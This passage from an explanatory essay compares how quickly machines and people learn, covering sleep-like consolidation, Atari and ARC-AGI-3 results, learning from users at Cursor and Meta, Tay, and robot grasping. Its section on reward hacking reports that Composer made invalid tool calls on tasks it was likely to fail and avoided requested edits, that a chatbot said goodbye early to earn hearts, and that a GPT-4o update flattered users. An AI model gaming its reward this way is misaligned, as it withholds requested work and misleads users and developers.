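Training a language model from scratch mostly avoids the difficulty, because the batches mix text on all subjects throughout training. The difficulty arises when a finished model has to learn something new.

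### Replay and sleep in artificial networks

The most direct remedy for catastrophic forgetting is to mix some of the old training examples with the new ones. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* notes that researchers originally saw this as an approximation of what the brain might do during sleep. If storing old examples is impractical, a network can generate imitations of them. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports that this prevents catastrophic forgetting on toy problems but is harder to make work on a larger scale.

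Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, tried something closer to sleep. After each new task, they fed the network random dots, which appeared more often where past images had been brighter on average. During this phase, each artificial neuron either fired or stayed silent. The weight between two neurons increased if the sending neuron fired and then the receiving one did, and decreased if the receiving neuron fired while the sending one was silent. The network received no old images or correct answers during this phase.

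They tested this on sets of images with ten categories each, such as the digits from 0 to 9. The network learned two categories at a time, and the table shows its accuracy on all ten at the end.

| Training | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| With a sleep phase after each task | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| With replay of 0.75% of old images | 80% | 55% | 39% |
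| With both | 86% | 68% | 58% |
| All tasks together | 98% | 88% | 72% |

The scores in the first row are what you would expect from a network that remembers only the last two of ten categories. Sleep more than doubled them, so the network can't have lost the earlier lessons completely. (In the bird example, too, the weight for a red breast was still 0.33 after the lesson on penguins.) But even with sleep and replay together, the network did worse than one that learned everything at once. Sleep also isn't always the best remedy. Another method, which allows only changes that should interfere little with old tasks, reached 77% on the digits without sleep or stored images, although it did worse than sleep on the photographs.

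More recently, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, designed a two-stage sleep phase for language models. In the first stage, the model switches on unused weights in its slower-changing parts and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have learned. In the second, which they call dreaming, the model writes its own practice material, and training rewards it for material that improves its performance.

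In one test, models learned to translate two languages that were new to them, Manchu and then Kalamang. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of its gains when it had to handle both. A model with three levels of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. In another test, models studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions without seeing the passages again. A model that had never read the passages answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary training on them raised this to only 32.0%. The full sleep method reached 46.2%, and the same method without dreaming reached 36.2%.

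### Paying in computation instead of hours

Machines, then, seem to need something like consolidation to keep learning without forgetting, but they don't have to stop working for it. A person's one brain must both handle the day's events and process them afterwards. A model's weights are a file, so a developer can keep the copies working with their current weights while other computers train a new version on what the copies recorded, mixed with older material. The copies switch to the new version when it is ready.

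In the earlier example, ten thousand copies needed 106 days of practice, or 159 if they stopped for eight hours every night. Suppose they needed those eight hours for consolidation. If the developer moved that work to 5,000 additional machines of the same kind, the copies could practise around the clock and finish in about 106 days, plus a few hours to process the last of the experience. This would save about 53 days but no computation, because fifteen thousand machines running for 106 days do the same amount of computation as ten thousand running for 159. Either way, the learner would use 50% more computation than one that needed no consolidation.

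This works only if the copies can usefully keep practising with slightly outdated weights. If tomorrow's practice depends on having absorbed today's, they have to wait. In-context learning can partly make up for the delay, because a copy can keep recent lessons in its context until the new weights arrive. Consolidation may also take less than eight hours if the developer divides it among more machines, up to the limits that apply to any training run.

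AlphaZero and OpenAI Five show that acting and training can happen at the same time on different hardware, as long as the data doesn't get too old before the training program uses it. But each program was learning a single game. The experiments on forgetting used small sets of images, a pair of languages or a few hundred passages, and treated waking and sleeping as alternating phases of one model. It is reasonable to infer from these two lines of research that a large model could consolidate many different subjects in the background while its copies keep working, but neither has demonstrated this.

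Developers may want their models to "sleep" even when forgetting isn't a problem. Dreaming raised the score in the reading test by ten percentage points without any new passages, which suggests that a model can learn more from the same experience by processing it offline. If consolidation added 50% to the computation for each hour of practice but cut the practice needed by a third, the total computation would stay the same and the model would finish in two-thirds of the time.

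## Learning unfamiliar games: machines and people compared

In the last experiment on sleep, language models improved by practising on material they had written themselves. Some game-playing programs go much further and do most of their practice inside their own predictions of a game. This has cut the real play they need by a factor of several hundred.

### Two hours of Atari

Atari games, the simple console games of the 1970s and 1980s, were the standard early test. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 of them from the screen and the score alone. For each game, a separate network started from random weights and played for about 38 days of game time, or over 900 hours. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had about 460 times as much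 experience. It reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 games, on a scale where random play scores 0%.

DQN was slow to learn partly because of what it learned from each move. It estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and training moved each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a player earns points only after fifty moves, those points affect the estimate for the first move only through the estimates in between, which takes many updates. DQN also had no separate training in how the game worked, so it learned little about what a move did when the move scored nothing.

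EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, learns to predict how a game will unfold. One part of its network condenses the screen into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any points earned. A third estimates which moves are promising and how much reward lies ahead. The program chains these predictions to simulate moves without playing them. It simulates 50 steps before each real move, much as AlphaZero searched ahead in chess, though AlphaZero used the exact rules rather than learned predictions. After each real move, training compares the predicted list with one computed from the actual next screen, so the program learns even when the score doesn't change.

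EfficientZero made 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or a little under two hours of play per game. Its median score was 109% of the human tester's, so it beat the tester on about half the games. Its mean score was higher, at 194%, because it scored extremely well on a few games. On the typical game, k was therefore about 1.

The program needed a lot of computation to do this. Its training drew about 31 million positions from the 100,000 recorded moves, so it used each move about 300 times. For nearly all of those positions, it searched again with its latest weights. These searches involved at least 1.5 billion imagined steps, or 15,000 for every real one.

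Later programs learned even more from the same two hours of play. EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the median to about 129%. The program in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) scored slightly above the human level, averaged over the middle half of the results, without any look-ahead search. It used a larger network and eight training updates per move. Extra computation can therefore reduce the experience a program needs even without imagined play.

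Imagined play is also only as good as the predictions it relies on. A program that has never seen a key open a door can't plan to use the key. The 26 games don't include the ones earlier programs failed at, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points.

The human tester, however, already knew what keys and doors were for. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish it, compared with about two for the original. Much of a person's speed in a new game evidently comes from earlier learning, which EfficientZero did not have.

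### Games without instructions

A fairer contest would use games that neither side has seen and that need little outside knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released such a test in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts. A model receives a prompt saying that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

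The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce. A game's first level is a kind of tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

For comparison, ARC Prize recruited 458 members of the public, who came to a test centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game they saw. About ten people tried most games, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve all the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which players finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried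 another did.

The score depends on the number of actions, which makes it a direct measure of experience. If a is the number of actions the model took to complete a level and h is the human figure,

level score = (h / a)²

with a maximum of 115%. Suppose people need 10 actions and a model needs 100. The ratio is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, so the model scores 1% for the level. With 20 actions it would score 25%. (In practice the official test stops a model once it has used five times the human figure, so a model that needed 100 actions would be cut off at 50 and score nothing.) Later levels count for more, and a model that finishes only the first three of five levels can't score above 40% for that game.

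A model could therefore score 30% either by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people took, or by finishing a few games efficiently and failing at the rest, so the score isn't the percentage of games it solved.

At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best human player. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median number of actions among players who completed the level, partly because one lucky choice could determine the old figure. The figure still excludes people who got stuck, so it describes a typical successful player.

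### From under 1% to 100%

The top model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.5%. ARC Prize later studied 160 attempts by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often noticed what an action did but failed to put their observations together. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to aim the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted actions as a result. Earlier learning speeds up a player when a new game works like an old one, but misleads the player when the games are only superficially alike.

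The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The first came from ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second came from a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long sessions.

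In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize announced its latest results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the 100% score also depended on an adapter, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

| Model | Results published in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved between moves |
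|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The number of actions is a better measure of learning speed than the score. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. For these games, k is therefore roughly 0.5, meaning the model needed about half as much experience as a person.

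ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It thought models might come to solve the games but would need far more exploration.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs to simulate a maze and predict how the guards moved, then checked the predictions against what happened. Much like EfficientZero, Astra tried out moves on a model of the game and saved its real actions for plans that worked in the model. But EfficientZero needs thousands of moves to build its model by adjusting weights, while Astra builds one within a session by reasoning about a few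 dozen observations.

### Why memory between moves mattered

A model that learns in context keeps everything it has learned about a game in the text of the session, so if the setup deletes part of that text, the model loses what it learned there.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done surprisingly badly on the benchmark for a model that could finish a Pokémon game. When OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts, they found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the session exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell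 the model could see about 42 screens at most. A long level can take people 50 actions, so the setup could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work everything out again before each move. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with its result. Where both setups solved a game at the same reasoning level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

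Those tests also show that extra thinking is a poor substitute for memory. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with maximum reasoning. A model set to "none" has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping a better record of the game itself. Faisal reports that the first-place paper in ARC Prize's 2026 awards used a related idea, storing everything a model saw and did and letting the model search that history with code.

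Constantin's headline goes too far, however, because the model also improved a great deal. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With their memory preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra at least 96.7% on harder private ones. Constantin rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which credits the model with the effect of the setup.

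Which setup is fair depends on what is being compared. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, although it seems to have suited some less than others. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves.

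### Doubts about the scores

The most serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private, but the format has been public since March, so a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, correctly used those tests' colour numbering although nobody had given it the numbering.

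Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 improved so much on ARC-AGI-3. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It scored 43.4, about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and only modestly better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less usual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be a fluke and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that the improvement went beyond one type of game, though it was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

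This evidence concerns Opus 5, and Astra may be different, but it would still be surprising if the companies had ignored such a prominent test. If the model had trained on similar games, the action counts would still be correct, because it has to discover the rules of each private game. However, k would then be 0.5 only for the kinds of puzzles the model had practised. The human players had presumably played video games before, too.

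Developers can also tailor software to the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with help from purpose-built software and 0% on another with the same help. In the open competition that ended in December, where teams could design systems specially for these games, the winner scored 72.56%.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games in that test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. That money mostly paid for the players' time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

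The action count leaves out thinking time, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves while the game waits. That is reasonable for a measure of experience, but it means that "more efficient than a person" is true only of experience. People's thinking isn't counted either, but their test sessions lasted 90 minutes and covered several games. In settings where events continue during a pause, such as traffic or conversation, a player that needed to think for a long time before each move would lose much of the advantage.

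The games are also predictable, and each has a definite goal. A player who works out what a key does can rely on it from then on. People and markets are less consistent, so a learner would need more observations to be equally sure of anything. ARC Prize says that Astra's results don't prove artificial general intelligence, and that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

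### Learning in a session and learning in training

These results seem to conflict with the language figures, in which a model takes in tens of thousands of times as many words as a child, or more, because the two measure different stages of learning. Astra needed an enormous amount of text and practice during training, which changed its weights. It then played the ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights fixed, taking a few dozen actions per level. The human players had also spent decades learning about the world before they played, so the action counts compare how two experienced learners handle something new.

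EfficientZero, at the other extreme, began each Atari game with random weights and no earlier training. It took 100,000 moves to match a person with two hours' practice, but it carried nothing it learned over to the next game.

All copies of a language model share the cost of its training. Spread over a billion sessions, the 143,000 years it would take to read Llama 3's training text aloud come to about 75 minutes each, less than the 90 minutes that ARC Prize's players spent at the test centre. No person can share the cost of a childhood in this way. (The sum leaves out practice by reinforcement learning, for which the companies publish no comparable figure.)

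When a new skill resembles what a model already knows, the relevant k may be the one for a single session, which is below 1 in these games. For less familiar skills, any further training has to be counted too. The models of March 2026 had also been through vast training, and they still scored below 1%. Later models improved partly through better memory and partly through changes to the models themselves. Outsiders can't tell how much practice on similar puzzles those changes involved, so they can't say how widely the low k applies.

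A model's learning within a session is also temporary. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research firm Forrester, class Astra as an early form of general intelligence but acknowledge that the learning observed so far is confined to one session. Unless someone saves the first copy's notes or trains the model on its record of play, a second copy has to work out the same game's rules again.

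## Learning from many users at once

Training on records of use matters most when copies of a model are already talking to millions of people. The most literal argument for fast machine learning is that a deployed system could hold a million conversations in an hour and learn from all of them. Most chatbots don't work this way, because their weights stay fixed until the company releases a new version. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly releasing a model, collecting its experience and training on it. It explains that this is hard because the company's training servers usually can't reach the systems in which users run the model, and those systems respond with text instead of scores.

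Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, is an exception. It has trained two of its models on what users do with their output, and releases new versions several times a day.

### How Cursor's models learn from programmers

Cursor's Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next and shows the guess as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

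0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show only suggestions above that threshold.

The training program makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to its reward. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a in situation s, and R is the reward, the gradient is the average of

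R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the current weights. After an update, the recorded responses are to the previous version's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new version and wait for users to react. In September 2025, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours, in which roughly 25 to 33 million requests would arrive.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together, these changes imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers a lot of distraction but is a narrow skill.

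Composer has a harder job. It is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its training loop in March 2026:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. The company gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
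3. The training program calculates how to change all the weights and updates them.
4. The new version takes a set of coding tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the loop begins again.

Each cycle takes about five hours, so if a cycle counts as one training step, only about 1,750 steps fit in a year, however many people use Composer.

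### Why billions of tokens bought a few per cent

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions given to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles these improvements took.

These gains look small beside billions of tokens a cycle, but a token is not a piece of feedback. Most of the tokens are presumably code and other text that Composer read or wrote, and a whole task may end in a single verdict from the user. If a task takes 50,000 tokens, two billion tokens contain only 40,000 verdicts. (Both numbers are illustrative.)

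Each verdict is also unreliable. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code because nobody noticed the fault. Even a clear failure doesn't show which of the agent's many actions caused it. Jackson and colleagues call the signal "noisy" and say that it "requires large batches to see progress", as expected for a task with a high critical batch size.

Noise makes a small improvement hard to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose the share of edits that survive rises from 50% to 51.1%, a relative gain of 2.28%. Cursor would need about 30,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 1,000 from each, chance alone would typically shift the comparison by about 2.2 percentage points, twice the real gain. Working out which changes to the weights would improve the model is harder than detecting that one version is better.

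Composer also had less to learn than a beginner, because it had already practised in simulated coding environments. These simulate a computer well but a human user badly, and live training mainly corrects that mismatch. The measured gains are therefore poor evidence of how fast a model could learn to program from users alone, which Cursor did not attempt.

### Learning from what users write back

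Users often explain what was wrong with a response in their next message, which is more informative than a click or a deleted line. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages were further attempts at the same request with feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

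The study tested two ways of learning from such conversations. In the first, the model rewrites its answer using the user's complaint. If the user says the answer needs statistics, for example, the model adds them. Training then makes the rewritten answer more likely than the original, so that the model's first answer is closer to the rewritten one.

The second method works even when the user gave no feedback on a request. A language model uses the user's past conversations to write a short description of their preferences, called a persona. The model being trained writes 64 answers to the request, and a separate network, called a reward model, scores them in light of the persona. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

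Both methods improved a small Llama model with 8 billion weights. Ten people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they preferred the trained models' answers about 73% of the time.

To test reasoning, Jin and colleagues used simulated users, because they had no public dataset of real people helping a model with hard problems. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The comments never included the right answer. After training on rewritten solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, including gains on science questions. But human experts had already marked which steps were wrong, so the simulated users' complaints were much more reliable than those of a student who is stuck.

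Real feedback needed a lot of cleaning. Training on rewrites raised scores on the researchers' two main sets of tests by 23.4 and 17.7 points when they filtered out the poor rewrites, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points when they didn't.

All this training used fixed data, so the model never interacted with the users. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's original answers with ones from Llama, so the users' complaints were about a different model's answers. Jin and colleagues expect major further gains from a live loop, but they didn't test one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also uses recorded conversations from WildChat. Its method shows the model the user's follow-up message, works out how the model would have answered if it had seen that message first, and trains it towards that answer. This improved how well models followed instructions without damaging their other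 abilities.

### A live loop at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that ran on live users. Meta offers AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It developed seven versions of the underlying model before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025, about one a month. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each release. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and up to 19.4% in depth (how much active users did).

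The loop was much slower than Cursor's, partly because people had to judge the conversations. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies, and Meta trained reward models on their choices and used those models to score the chat model's replies during practice. These judgments went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on choices up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on the next batch of live chats 50.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Once it had trained on that batch too, agreement rose to 64.4%.

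Fresh conversations also helped the chat model. In one test, Meta trained one copy of a model on conversations with the latest version and another copy on older conversations. The first copy had 10.6% more engagement depth. This supports Cursor's view that a learner needs responses to its current behaviour, which would make a large stock of old conversations less useful.

People may chat longer with a character because it is more entertaining or because it takes longer to give them what they want, so higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. Nie and colleagues show that a company can steadily make a model more appealing by learning from its users. But on most standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Meta's last version before launch did somewhat worse than the Llama model it started from.

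### Learning to win the reward

A model trained on users' responses learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the company or the users wanted. When a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

Composer did this in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly written command to open a file. A task that ended in an invalid call therefore earned no penalty, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

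The other hack was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward on code it didn't write, and it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Giving zero reward for doing nothing was right for Tab, but it let Composer avoid work that people had asked it to do.

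Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because users who need working code will notice them. That is reasonable when users can check the result, but much less reassuring when a bad answer is pleasant to read.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with Meta's general chatbot. They trained a model to earn heart emojis, which users had given to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, and compared three versions that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts.

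| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye before the user had finished, sometimes turn after turn. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

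OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

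OpenAI called this an early assessment, and changes to memory and training data may have contributed along with the ratings. This was also an ordinary release, not a model learning continuously from its users. But the episode shows how feedback can mislead people as well as training programs. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

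The problem became clear about three days after the release began. In that time, a five-hour loop could have produced fourteen more versions, each trained on the approval of users who liked the previous one.

Meta had the same problem with its characters. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give a thumbs-up near the end of a chat, where polite flattery is common, and rarely for a useful clarifying question. They used such signals only to help select good examples and did not train on them directly. Even the annotators' preferences could be misleading. A reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of users' conversations, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Meta has since treated scores above 65% as a warning that the chat model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

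### What Tay learned

The usual cautionary tale about learning from users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline that evening. In many accounts, Twitter users taught it to be racist in less than a day. Microsoft encouraged this reading in its first statement, saying "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Fortune by Ingram, 2016).

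The evidence that Tay learned rapidly is weak. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced many of the worst messages to a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever a user typed. A program that repeats a sentence on request has not learned it in any lasting sense. The blog's author at first believed that Tay then reused these phrases in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after finding no examples.

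Not every offensive message came from the command. The blog describes one case where Tay linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler without such a prompt, apparently by badly combining phrases from text it already had. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) also reports that some replies were Tay's own, and that Microsoft never disclosed the exact flaw. The blog's author had no access to the code, and so could not rule out that Tay learned something from its users that day. But the famous messages are mostly evidence of a badly chosen feature, and are weak evidence of how fast a chatbot can learn.

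### What a thousand conversations can teach

A thousand conversations is very few for a large chatbot, but enough to teach some things. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, placed a small talking robot beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. The robot had six settings, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. Choosing between them was a bandit problem. After each encounter, the robot updated its estimate of how well that setting worked and then favoured the settings most likely to be best.

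The researchers ran about 480 encounters with each of three rewards. When the reward was for an encounter that ended with a goodbye or thanks, slow detailed speech and fast detailed speech failed in all 17 attempts, and the robot largely stopped using them. The other four settings succeeded 33% to 39% of the time, too close together to rank reliably. When the reward was for a conversation of at least two turns, fast detailed speech was one of the two best settings, succeeding about 60% of the time. When the reward was for a high user rating, detailed speech at normal speed led halfway through, but concise speech at normal speed had overtaken it by the end.

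A few hundred conversations can therefore expose a habit that puts off nearly everyone, but they are too few to measure small differences reliably. With enough users, a chatbot could collect a thousand conversations in minutes, where the robot needed a week or more. That would make it much quicker to choose among six settings, but it would help less with rare signals. At the rate Meta measured, a thousand messages would receive about one heart.

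One person's needs are harder to learn this way. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. Training that averages over everyone tends to favour the majority and give little weight to what only one user wants, which the system can't learn from other people's conversations.

The persona is a way around this, because the system can store a description of each user and give it to the model without changing the weights. The rewrite-trained model's answers fit the user's preferences better than ChatGPT's original answers 62.5% of the time with a persona and 54.6% without one. But the description has to come from that user's own conversations, which happen when the user chooses. More users help the model learn what people in general want. In the same study, the model learned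 more from 1,268 people's data than from an equal amount of data from ten people.

Having more conversations also doesn't bring delayed results any sooner. Han and colleagues checked whether hearts predicted retention, defined as new users still being active 8 to 14 days after they first used the chatbot. Even if a million people joined on the same morning, Meta would still have to wait two weeks for the full answer. A company can instead train on an early sign such as hearts, and users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to stay. But training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye too soon.

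Composer now usually gets a response from users within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect future agents to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Some faults in code will still take months to show up, even if the system trains on a thousand times as many users.

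## Learning in the physical world

Robots can't practise as easily as game-playing programs. A robot arm moves at its own speed and wears out, and if it knocks a cup off the table, somebody has to put the cup back before the arm can try again.

### Google's grasping robots

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google experiment in which between 6 and 14 real robot arms practised in parallel for two months, reaching into bins of household and office objects. They made about 800,000 attempts to pick something up. All the arms used the same network, which took in a camera image and a possible movement of the gripper and estimated the chance that the movement would lead to a successful grasp. The program compared many possible movements, started the most promising one, and repeated the comparison two to five times a second.

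The arms needed little supervision, as people only had to turn the system on and change the objects from time to time. The bins had sloping sides, which stopped objects from getting wedged in the corners. The program counted a grasp as successful if the fingers had not closed fully, or if the bin looked different after the arm let go. Grasping therefore had two of the features that made games easy to practise, a quick restart and an automatic score.

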